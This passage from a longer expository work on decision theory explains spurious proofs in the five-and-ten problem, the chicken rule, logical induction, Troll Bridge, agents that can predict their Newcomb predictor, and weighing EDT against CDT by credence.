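Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent turns down the $10 because it can prove that it would get $0 for taking it, and it can prove this only because it turns down the $10. The proof is valid and its conclusion is true, even though this sounds circular. "If A = 10 then U = 0" rules out only the case where the agent takes the $10 and receives something other than $0.

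Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program must eventually stop searching. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so a time limit doesn't protect the agent if the limit is long enough.

A forum post, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, isolates the mistake with a simpler program that chooses between coffee, worth 1, and death, worth −100. Its rule is "if I can prove that I will choose death, choose death; otherwise, have coffee". Since a proof that it will choose death would make it choose death, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and the program dies. The post points out that the five-and-ten agent contains a similar rule. If it can prove that it will take the $5, it can prove P, and so it takes the $5. Both programs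 wrongly treat a proof that they will do something as a reason to do it.

### Why more thinking doesn't help

The agent makes the mistake of taking the $5 whenever its search is long enough to find the spurious proof. With a shorter search, it takes the $10 by default. Rechecking the proof wouldn't help, because the proof contains no error. Experience wouldn't help either, because the agent expects $5, receives $5, and never sees what would have happened if it had taken the $10.

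A little doubt doesn't solve the problem. If the agent is only 95% sure that it faces this choice, the same argument can still apply within that 95%. Doubt about its own hardware can give the rejected act a well-defined value that still isn't sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. An agent that always goes left for this reason is mistaking the effects of the damage for effects of going right.

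### Which proof the agent finds first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer program would look for any proofs about what each bill pays and then take the better one. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it should take the $10, because it can prove from the world's code that each bill pays its face value.

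This stops working when the world is more complicated. Suppose that the world's program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The honest proof now has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it, because it depends on the agent never taking that bill. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, makes this point and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of proposals built on updateless choice.)

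In Slepnev's main example, an agent receives proofs from a separate program and checks that they are valid. The program looks for a proof that taking the $5 is the best the agent can do. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, which makes the claim true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. An agent that checks every step can therefore still take the $5 instead of the $10, depending on which valid proofs it receives.

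Slepnev's earlier agent, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), avoids the mistake by collecting every proof up to a fixed length, instead of stopping at the first, and taking the act with the highest payoff in any of them. Suppose that the limit is long enough to include the straightforward proof that the $10 bill pays $10. The agent will then take the $5 only if it has also proved that the $5 bill pays at least $10. But it would receive only $5, so its proof system would have proved something false. If the system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, this can't happen. A spurious proof that the $10 bill pays nothing doesn't affect the choice, because the agent ignores all but the highest payoff.

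Searching longer proofs helps this agent, up to the length of the honest proof. But someone has to choose the length limit, and Slepnev later complained that the right one can't be worked out from the world's program alone. If the limit is too short, the agent may find a spurious proof and miss the honest one.

### The chicken rule

The spurious argument depends on how the program responds to a proof. In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum exchange about the Löb step, one participant notes that proving the program will take an action is different from taking it. A program could respond to a proof that it will take the $5 by taking the $10.

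Vladimir Nesov had already designed an agent based on this idea, and Slepnev (2011) published the design with a proof in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent decides in three steps with the help of an oracle, which is an imaginary device that can tell it whether any given statement has a proof in its system.

1. If there is a proof that it will not take some act, it takes that act at once.
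2. Otherwise, for each act, it finds a payoff that it can prove the act leads to.
3. It takes the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, also known as "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose the agent could prove that taking the $10 bill pays $0. It can also prove, by reading the world's code, that taking it pays $10. Both statements can be true only if the agent never takes the $10, so it could prove that it won't. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, and its system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, the agent can't prove that taking the $10 pays $0. It finds only the true payoffs and takes the $10. For the same reason, it takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's program.

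The chicken rule blocks every argument that proves something about an act by first proving that the agent won't perform it. But the rule also means that the agent can't prove what it will do before it acts, even though it knows every line of its program. An outsider who trusts the proof system can show in a few lines that the agent takes the $10. The agent can't complete this argument, because the argument assumes that the system is sound, and the system can't prove its own soundness.

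Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds this unsatisfactory because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge." He adds that it is unclear whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different worry, about an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, so that a brain scan can show it is about to take the $5. If the chicken rule covers this kind of evidence, an agent that sees the scan takes the $10 and makes the scan wrong, so the scan can't be reliable if the agent can read it. If the rule covers only formal proofs from the source code, the agent can learn its act from the scan, and the original problem may return.

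Real computers don't have oracles, so Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) uses a version of the rule that doesn't need one. The agent searches until it has one proof about the payoff of each act. Let L be the length of the longest proof. The agent then checks all proofs shorter than some much larger limit, such as 10^L, and if one of them shows that it won't take some act, it takes that act.

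If the agent's first proof about the $10 bill were spurious, its second search would also find the genuine one. Combining the two would make the agent take the $10, contradicting its own proof. The agent doesn't have to remain ignorant of its action forever. A long enough proof could show what it does by simulating the program step by step, but the program acts before reaching that proof. The design can still fail if the spurious proof is so much shorter than the genuine one that the second search misses the genuine one.

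### What the agent knows about its search

Benson-Tilsen asked which self-knowledge causes the five-and-ten problem. The problem arises only if the agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs, because it has to infer "I will accept that proof before any other proof about the $10 bill" from "there is a proof that the $10 bill pays $0".

He studied agents that have an oracle and test the possible payoffs of each act in a known order, accepting the first payoff they can prove. He showed that an agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff tested for each act. His theorem gives the following results for the two bills, with possible payoffs of $0, $5 and $10 and ties going to the $10 bill.

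| First payoff tested for the $5 bill | First payoff tested for the $10 bill | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 or $10 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Any | $5 or $10 | $10 |

In the first row, the agent knows that if it could prove it won't take the $10, it would accept a payoff of $0 for that bill and at least $5 for the other, and so would take the $5. Löb's theorem needs only this implication to give a proof that the agent won't take the $10. In the second row, the agent can't complete this argument. If its proof system were inconsistent, it would accept $0 for both bills and break the tie by taking the $10, and the system can't prove its own consistency.

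Someone who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can't tell which of these orders is safe. Benson-Tilsen proved that the only search order guaranteed to find the best act is one that tests the highest possible payoff first for every act. If the agent could prove that it won't take some act, it would also accept that the act yields the highest payoff, which would push it towards taking the act. He regards this as a form of the chicken rule, with knowledge of the highest possible payoff replacing the explicit instruction.

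However, this design doesn't always keep the agent ignorant of its choice. Suppose that $10 is the highest possible payoff and the agent tests it first for both bills. If the agent can prove that it won't take the $5, it accepts a payoff of $10 for each bill and breaks the tie by taking the $10. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't take the $5. It also has a spurious but harmless proof that the $5 bill would pay $10. If the list of possible payoffs went up to $100, a proof that the agent won't take a bill would make that bill look better, so the agent would be unable to prove its choice.

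### What "if I took the $10" should mean

One response, in a comment headed *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, is that spurious proofs come from using the "if" of formal logic in place of the "if" of "what would happen if". This seems right, and the program that avoids the mistake about its own output still makes it about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a design that tests the best outcomes first, and apply it to a program that always outputs "Low", where the payoffs are 1 for Low, 2 for Medium and 3 for High. It is easy to prove that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that if it did, it would get 3. The design may then recommend Medium as the program's best option.

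Ruling out proofs about one's own act doesn't always give the right answer either. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example in which option 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while option 2 pays 5. The agent takes option 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays 10.

If the agent took option 1, there would be a proof that taking option 1 implies that arithmetic is consistent. There would also be a proof that the agent takes option 1, since the proof system can verify what the agent does once the agent has found the first proof. Together these would prove that arithmetic is consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. So it is provable that if the agent takes option 1, it gets 0. The agent takes option 2 and gets 5, although almost everyone believes that arithmetic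 is consistent and that option 1 would have paid 10.

An obvious remedy is to ask what a different program would get in the agent's place. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent consider copies of itself that each take a fixed act at this decision, and choose the act of the copy that does best. In the five-and-ten problem, the copies get $5 and $10, and no proof about the original program can affect those amounts. One commenter objected that this works by separating the agent from its surroundings, which was the original difficulty. Benson-Tilsen notes that comparing other programs would give correct answers in his model, but he wants agents that can also use logic to recognise copies of themselves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, an agent that imagines replacing only itself misses that the copy would act differently too.

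FDT faces this difficulty because it asks what would follow if the agent's function gave an output that it doesn't give. The five-and-ten problem shows that self-knowledge can spoil the comparison between options even when nobody has predicted the agent and no lesion influences it. Demski and Garrabrant use the case to show that we don't fully understand how any agent that knows what it will do can compare its options. They don't expect intelligent machines to lose money in this way.

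People seem to choose correctly in this problem. Someone who knows that they will take the $10 might find it hard to imagine taking the $5, and might even conclude that they would have to be blind to do it. They still take the $10, because this absurd prediction is about the worse option. The formal agent never takes the $10 because it makes its absurd prediction about that option instead.

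## Newcomb-like cases for a program uncertain of its own output

The programs in the five-and-ten problem work only with proofs, so they have either proved a statement about their own action or they haven't. A program could instead give the statement a probability. If it has read its own code but hasn't finished working out what the code does, it might be 60% sure that it will take one box in Newcomb's problem. It can then use EDT's formula without dividing by zero, and take one box even though it knows every line of its program. But this works only while it is uncertain what it will do, and a program that thinks for longer may lose the million.

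### Knowing the code but not the output

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose algorithm you know but whose output you don't. You might not know the input, because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you might know the input but not have done the calculation, for example if the computer reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. With enough thought you could work out the digit, but not how the coin landed. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, meaning that the fact follows from what you already know but you haven't worked it out.

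Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. In formal logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 7". An agent that obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not it has done the calculation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

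The same law applies to an agent's beliefs about itself. If its program is deterministic and the agent knows both the code and the input, the output follows from what it knows. A reasoner that obeyed the laws of probability perfectly would then give one act probability 1 and every other act probability 0, so it could use EDT to evaluate only the act it was going to perform.

Demski and Garrabrant use a video game player called Alexei to illustrate what standard models of agents take for granted. Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he always knows what a given game would do if he pressed a given button. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't part of the game. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent must think about its own program. If it tries to predict its decision by running that program, it won't get the prediction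 until it has finished deciding.

### One-boxing while the question is open

Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program and fills the box according to the result, but a hardware fault reverses the forecast 1% of the time. The program knows this and is currently 60% sure that it will output "one box".

| | Box is full | Box is empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program outputs "one box" | 59.4% | 0.6% | 60% |
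| Program outputs "both boxes" | 0.4% | 39.6% | 40% |

Given that the program outputs "one box", the chance that the box is full is 59.4 / 60, or 99%. Given that it outputs "both boxes", the chance is 0.4 / 40, or 1%. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the program takes one box.

The program considers learning what a certain piece of code outputs, which is a mathematical fact. The predictor's copy runs the same code, so the program would also learn what the copy outputs. It doesn't think that it affects the predictor. FDT reaches the same answer, but unlike FDT, conditioning on the output also changes the program's beliefs about whatever might explain that output. This difference doesn't matter here, but it will in a case about a bridge.

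Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced updateless decision theory, already relied on logical uncertainty. Dai's agent treats the world as a collection of programs. For each output it could give, it uses its "mathematical intuition" to assign probabilities to the ways those programs might run. It then gives the output with the highest expected utility. Dai didn't say how mathematical intuition works, and described maximising expected utility over mathematical possibilities as a placeholder until someone settled how to deal with mathematical uncertainty.

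### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for such intuitions called *logical induction*. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%. The reasoner updates its prices every day as a theorem prover gradually settles which statements are true, and traders buy and sell shares at those prices.

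Suppose the reasoner always prices shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, where n is the number of the day. A trader who sells one share a day will collect 20 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining 10 cents a day on average. Or suppose shares in "this program outputs 'one box'" are priced at 60 cents and shares in "this program outputs 'both boxes'" at 30 cents. If the program must do one or the other, a trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents and is certain to receive $1.

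A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses don't. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit it with a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). The restriction on speed matters because someone who knows a mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't can always win a bet against it. The reasoner only has to avoid losing forever to traders who bet on patterns that are easy to spot.

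The 2016 paper includes an algorithm that meets this standard. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, lists twelve properties one might want in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors with only two of these in mind, that a computer can carry out the reasoning and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and the other ten follow from those two. For example, a logical inductor's price for the claim that a digit of π is 7 approaches 10 cents if there's no quick way to predict the digits.

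Several of the theorems concern the reasoner's beliefs about itself.

- *Introspection.* A statement can be about the market's own prices, such as "on day n, this share will cost between 60 and 80 cents". For any regular sequence of such statements, the reasoner comes to give high probability to the true ones and low probability to the false ones, apart from cases very close to the boundary.
- *Paradox resistance.* Consider the statement "on day n, the market will price this statement below 80 cents". If the price is low, the statement is true and the share is a bargain. If the price is high, the statement is false and the share is worthless. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no quick trader can tell which side of it the market will end up on.
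- *Trust in its own logic.* The reasoner learns to expect that its proof system won't produce a contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even if the length grows very fast from day to day. But it never becomes certain that the system is consistent in general.
- *Self-trust.* The reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones.

Paradox resistance resembles the equilibrium in Death in Damascus, where a CDT agent's confidence that it will stay settles at the point where staying and fleeing look equally good. In both cases, an agent that can predict itself accurately never becomes certain of what it will do, because any confident prediction would lead it to do otherwise.

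These theorems give little assurance about any single decision because they describe long-run behavior. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoner may take a very long time to reach it. One theorem shows that a logical inductor whose prices are all set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor. The researchers also note that their algorithm wastes computing resources and isn't a method for making decisions.

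### Choosing by conditional beliefs

The program can easily be extended to make decisions. It finds the expected payoff of each act, conditional on the statement that it outputs that act, and performs the act with the highest expected payoff. Some researchers call this rule logical inductor decision theory, or LIDT. A commenter on *Decisions are not about changing the world* calls it "LIEDT", for logical inductor EDT, and says it has a few problems.

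A logical inductor learns to predict its own habits. If the program has always taken the $5 bill, the probability it assigns to taking the $10 bill falls towards zero. A trader who thinks the program is wrong about the $10 bill can bet on what the bill would pay, but the bet is called off if the program doesn't take it. The trader never collects, so the program's mistake isn't corrected. This is similar to the five-and-ten problem, except that the false belief lasts because the program never tests it, rather than because the program has proved it.

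Exploration solves this, because the trader sometimes gets to collect. Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge* describes exploration as a relative of the chicken rule and lists the steps between them:

1. If you can prove that you won't take an act, take it.
2. If you give an act probability zero, take it.
3. If you give an act a probability below some small threshold, take it.
4. With some small probability, take an act at random.

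The first two rules are nearly the same for an agent that gives probability zero only to what it can refute. The third also covers acts so rare that the agent has little experience of them. The fourth replaces the agent's own uncertainty with an outside source of randomness.

### An agent that works out the prediction first

A logically uncertain program takes one box because it hasn't yet worked out what the predictor forecast. The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast. The predictor is much weaker and can't run the agent's program, but it can reason about the agent in general terms.

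Once the agent has run the predictor's program and learned the forecast, it is like Neal's participants who know what the predictor forecasts for their group. Its choice is no longer evidence about what is in the opaque box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the forecast was. The predictor can infer, without running the agent's program, that the agent will work out the forecast and take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,000, whereas a less powerful agent would have got $1,000,000.

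*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes two cases for agents that search for proofs, one of which is based on a model of Slepnev's. The cases use Peano arithmetic and ZFC, a standard system of set theory that can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. In both, the agent first looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act yields $1,000,000, and so on, and takes the act in the first proof it finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box.

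In the case that goes well, the agent uses ZFC but can only check proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor uses Peano arithmetic with no limit. The agent can't complete the predictor's search, but it can prove in a few lines that it takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. It therefore proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box. This can be proved in Peano arithmetic by working through the agent's calculation step by step, so the predictor fills the box.

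The agent does badly when it and the predictor swap proof systems and limits. The agent can now work through the predictor's whole search. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both boxes either way. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

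A comment on the post points out that the agent in the bad case doesn't know that the predictor's proof system is consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would yield nothing but doesn't prove that it would yield the million.

Random exploration doesn't help here. A weak predictor can't foresee the agent's random choices, so the box is empty even when the agent explores by taking one box, just as it would be for a known two-boxer in Newcomb's problem. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* points out that a conditioning agent with exploration will therefore take both boxes. It proposes a different way of calculating what would happen if the agent took one box, but according to a note later added at the top, the proposal has major flaws.

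An agent could also try to stop thinking early, reasoning that the predictor can foresee one-boxing only if the agent decides quickly. But it would need to think long enough to see that the predictor is reliable, and stop soon enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning. There may be no stopping point that meets both conditions.

If the agent meets the same predictor many times and the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, taking one box now can lead the predictor to fill the opaque box in later rounds. Any decision theory can recommend one-boxing in that case, because the benefit is an ordinary causal one. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that plays once or cares little about the future.

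Being able to predict others can be a disadvantage even when they aren't trying to predict you in detail. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows only that the program is a very good predictor, and writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would get it nothing, so the person gets $9 and the program gets $1. Writing 1 is the program's best reply to 9, but the person could risk writing 9 only because the program was sure to predict it.

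### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, an agent goes wrong because of what it concludes about its own program, whereas in agent simulates predictor it loses by learning too much about the predictor's program. Demski credits the *Troll Bridge* results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth +10, and taking a worse route through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, the troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10.

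In the simplest version, the agent looks for proofs of what each act pays and performs the act with the highest payoff it has proved. If it proves nothing better, it takes the stream. A dumb reason means that the agent's proof system, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent, in which case it could prove anything, including that crossing is a good idea. Almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent proves that it isn't, using Löb's theorem:

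1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's code makes it cross only if it has also proved that crossing pays 0 or +10.
3. Its system has then proved that crossing pays two different amounts. The system can also verify that the agent crosses, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does pay −10.
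5. So if there is a proof that crossing pays −10, crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.
6. The agent finds it and takes the stream.

This agent uses the method that avoids spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, so *Troll Bridge* shows that the method isn't enough. The agent's choice is understandable, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own system is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

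One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its system is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Demski agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but compared it to rejecting a chess move because you assume you would have to be mad to make it, and so would play badly afterwards. That is circular, since the move looks mad only because you avoid it. You can't judge whether the move is mad until you work out what it leads to.

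Demski's probabilistic version is harder to defend. The agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic can refute and takes the act with the highest expected utility. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, but it crosses anyway. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so only the chicken rule could have made it cross, and the troll therefore blew up the bridge. Once again, a proof that crossing yields −10 would imply that crossing does yield −10, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent becomes certain that crossing yields −10 and takes the stream.

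An agent that was 99.9% sure it would be crossing for a good reason should value crossing at 9.98. Demski points out that the agent in this problem would refuse to cross even if an explosion lost it only 0.000001. Crossing would then be worth the risk if the chance of safety were more than about one in ten million, but the agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion.

The argument also applies to a logically uncertain agent that could cross without proving anything, because it only concerns what the agent would do if it had found a proof that crossing is bad. An agent that believes the proofs it finds would then cross only by exploring or by following the chicken rule, and the troll punishes both. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent using a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, until it notices the argument from Löb's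 theorem and never chooses to cross again.

An agent that learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs can avoid this. Even if the troll would blow up the bridge whenever the agent explores, an agent that starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing will cross every time and never learn that exploring is dangerous. The logical agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs, but this agent's success depends on them.

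Demski calls *Troll Bridge* "the real smoking lesion". The inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the explosion to cancer. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that something is wrong with it. In the smoking lesion, once an agent notices its urge to smoke, smoking may give it no further evidence of the lesion. Here, the agent would need to know that its own logic is sound, which a sound agent of this kind can't prove. The tickle defence therefore fails even though the agent has its complete source code.

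*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the error in a similar argument to a backwards step in the proof, from the agent's act to the proof search that caused it. CDT blocks this kind of reasoning about physical causes by ignoring what an act reveals about its own causes. When the post appeared, nobody had found a good equivalent for mathematical facts.

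Dropping the chicken rule would stop the troll's argument, but spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind would return, and Demski considers those much more common. He leaves open the possibility that *Troll Bridge* is too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically about itself will be vulnerable to cases like this.

### Deciding from a state of less knowledge

The agents in these two cases do worse when they think for longer, so one remedy is to decide earlier. A *logically* updateless agent would extend updateless choice to mathematics by choosing a policy based on the beliefs it had before doing certain calculations.

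*Predictable Exploration* explains how a logical inductor could do this. The program runs the market for a short time and uses the prices to choose a policy, which specifies what to do at any prices the market might reach later. It then runs the market for much longer and follows the policy. The post calls this a "hackish version of logical updatelessness".

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, also by Demski, applies the idea to the agent simulates predictor problem. After a short run, the market's prices don't yet settle the forecast, but they may already reflect that the predictor is good at foreseeing policies. The program then expects the policy "take one box whatever the later prices are" to lead to a full box, so it adopts that policy. Later, the prices show that the box is full, but the program still takes only that box and forgoes the extra $1,000. Demski still calls policy selection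 "a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight".

The same approach might help with the troll. A program that adopted a policy of crossing before it found the argument from Löb's theorem could keep crossing afterwards. Whether this would work depends on whether the troll counts sticking to an old policy as a dumb reason to cross.

It is hard to decide how long the short run should be. If it is too long, the market works out the forecast and the program takes both boxes, but if it is too short, the prices may be nonsense. The theorems about logical inductors don't identify a day when the prices become trustworthy, since they would hold even if somebody had ruined the prices on day 23. *Predictable Exploration* considers adding more stages, in which the program decides how to decide, but the program would still have to rely on the first stage.

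In XOR blackmail, an agent can evaluate its policy from an obvious earlier point, before the letter arrives, but a mathematical fact has no such earlier point. Suppose a reliable predictor offers a deal that depends on the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is odd, he asks you for $100. If it is even, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid had it been odd. If you have no idea what the digit is, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If you have worked out that it is odd, paying only loses you $100.

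A logically updateless agent pays, because it decides as though it hadn't done the calculation. But the digit always followed from the definition of π, so the agent's beliefs changed without any new evidence. The agent has to imagine not knowing the digit while still being able to understand the deal, estimate the odds and work out what the predictor will do. There might be no such state of mind if the digit followed quickly from something the agent needs for that reasoning.

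### Which function is the agent computing?

So far, the agent has known its own code and how the predictor's program relates to it. In practice, the relationship may be hard to recognise, and the three theories require different amounts of this knowledge.

| Theory | What the agent has to identify | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | A statement describing its act, with a probability above zero | Why anything else is correlated with the act |
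| CDT | Its physical act and what that act affects | Other places where its program runs |
| FDT | The function it computes, and everything that computes or models it | Correlations that don't depend on the function |

CDT needs the least knowledge about functions, but it still has to identify a physical act, which isn't trivial. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a detailed description of a computer contains no single thing called "the action", only transistors that together produce it. Treating the action as one simple event leaves out some effects of choosing it. For example, if one option takes so much calculation that the machine might overheat, a model that ignores the transistors won't include that risk.

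FDT has the same difficulty and a larger one, because it must also find every other place where its function matters. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent that is written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. Recognising exact copies wouldn't be enough, either. In their example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.

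- Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.
- Betraying is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

An FDT agent that understands this connection cooperates. Without that understanding, it treats the opponent's move as fixed, so betraying is always worth 1 more than cooperating.

The agent may also be unsure whether it faces a copy. Let r be the probability that the opponent computes the same function, and suppose the opponent's move is otherwise independent of the agent's. Cooperating gains 1 if the opponent is a copy and loses 1 if it isn't, so FDT recommends cooperating when r is more than one half. Even an agent that knows its own program perfectly may have no good way to estimate r, because whether two programs compute the same function is a mathematical question it may not have answered.

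EDT doesn't require an answer to this question. If the opponent's past moves have matched the agent's 80% of the time, and the agent has no better evidence, EDT gives the same values of 1.6 and 1.4 without an explanation of why they match. The drawback is that an EDT agent responds to every correlation it can't explain away, including the ones in the smoking lesion and *Troll Bridge*.

An agent that searches for proofs about the world's program doesn't need to locate copies of itself in advance, because any valid proof that it is facing a copy identifies the copy. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as an advantage of the proof-based version of updateless decision theory. But the approach needs an oracle, and it fails in worlds that involve chance or contain other agents searching for proofs about it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that reasoning about what logically follows from an act may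 not be the right way to define what would happen if the agent performed it.

Knowing that another program computes the same function doesn't help an agent whose decision theory fails to take that into account. Soares and Fallenstein extend their computer virus example to a researcher who has stolen a CDT agent's original code. She will threaten the agent only if a run of that code shows that the agent would pay. Before she decides, the agent can modify itself so that it always refuses. It knows that the simulated agent will have the same opportunity and will make the same choice, because they share the same code. But CDT treats the simulated agent's choice as fixed. If the agent is sure that the simulated agent would pay, it expects a threat whatever it does, and refusing would then cost $150 million instead of $100 million. It would therefore pay up to $49 million to avoid the modification,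 even though modifying itself would have prevented the threat.

Schwarz also questions FDT's assumptions about self-knowledge. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent is certain it follows FDT and stays certain while it considers each act. To consider an act that FDT rejects, the agent must then suppose something mathematically false. Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses this act in this problem. Such agents are possible, so the supposition isn't contradictory, though some of them may not follow FDT. An agent that reasoned this way could no longer take for granted which theory it follows.

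## Agents unsure which decision theory is right or which one they follow

An agent can be unsure which decision theory is correct and, separately, unsure which theory it follows. A philosopher might be 99% sure that CDT is right and still find that she takes one box whenever the money is real. A program might know from its code that it follows EDT but suspect that EDT is mistaken. In Newcomb's problem, uncertainty about which theory is correct affects how much weight each theory's recommendation should get. Uncertainty about which theory the agent follows affects how much it would learn from its own choice, and so can change what EDT recommends.

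### Weighing the theories by credence

In his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, Robert Nozick proposed giving some weight to both EDT and CDT. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes using the agent's credences as the weights. Let c be the agent's credence that EDT is correct, and suppose for simplicity that CDT is the only alternative. If V is an act's value under EDT and U its value under CDT, the act's score is

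c × V(A) + (1 − c) × U(A)

With a 90% predictor, one-boxing is better by $799,000 under EDT and worse by $1,000 under CDT. It has the higher score when

c × $799,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

which means that c must be more than 0.125%, or one in 800. An agent that is 99% sure of CDT should still take one box, by a margin of $7,000.

The 0.125% threshold depends on the agent's choice being strong evidence about whether the box is full. Let g be the chance that the box is full given one-boxing, minus the chance given two-boxing. The condition for taking one box is then c × g > 0.001, where c is the agent's credence in EDT. With the 90% predictor, g is 0.8, which gives the 0.125% threshold. If the agent's self-knowledge screens off its choice from the prediction, g is zero, and even certainty in EDT gives it no reason to take one box.

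The smoking lesion works the same way, with g as the difference in the chance of cancer. In the earlier example, g was about 0.434 for an agent that knew nothing about its urge, so a 0.23% credence in EDT is enough to favour refraining. For an agent that notices its urge, g is zero and both theories recommend smoking.

MacAskill's main evidence for weighing is that people's intuitions change with the stakes. Suppose the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes seems wrong. Now suppose the transparent box holds such a wish, and the opaque box holds either nothing or another wish plus a stick of gum. Taking only the opaque box seems wrong. EDT recommends one box in both cases and CDT recommends two, so neither theory matches both intuitions. The weighing rule matches both, even for someone who plays the two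 games at once, because the choice matters far more according to EDT in the first case and according to CDT in the second.

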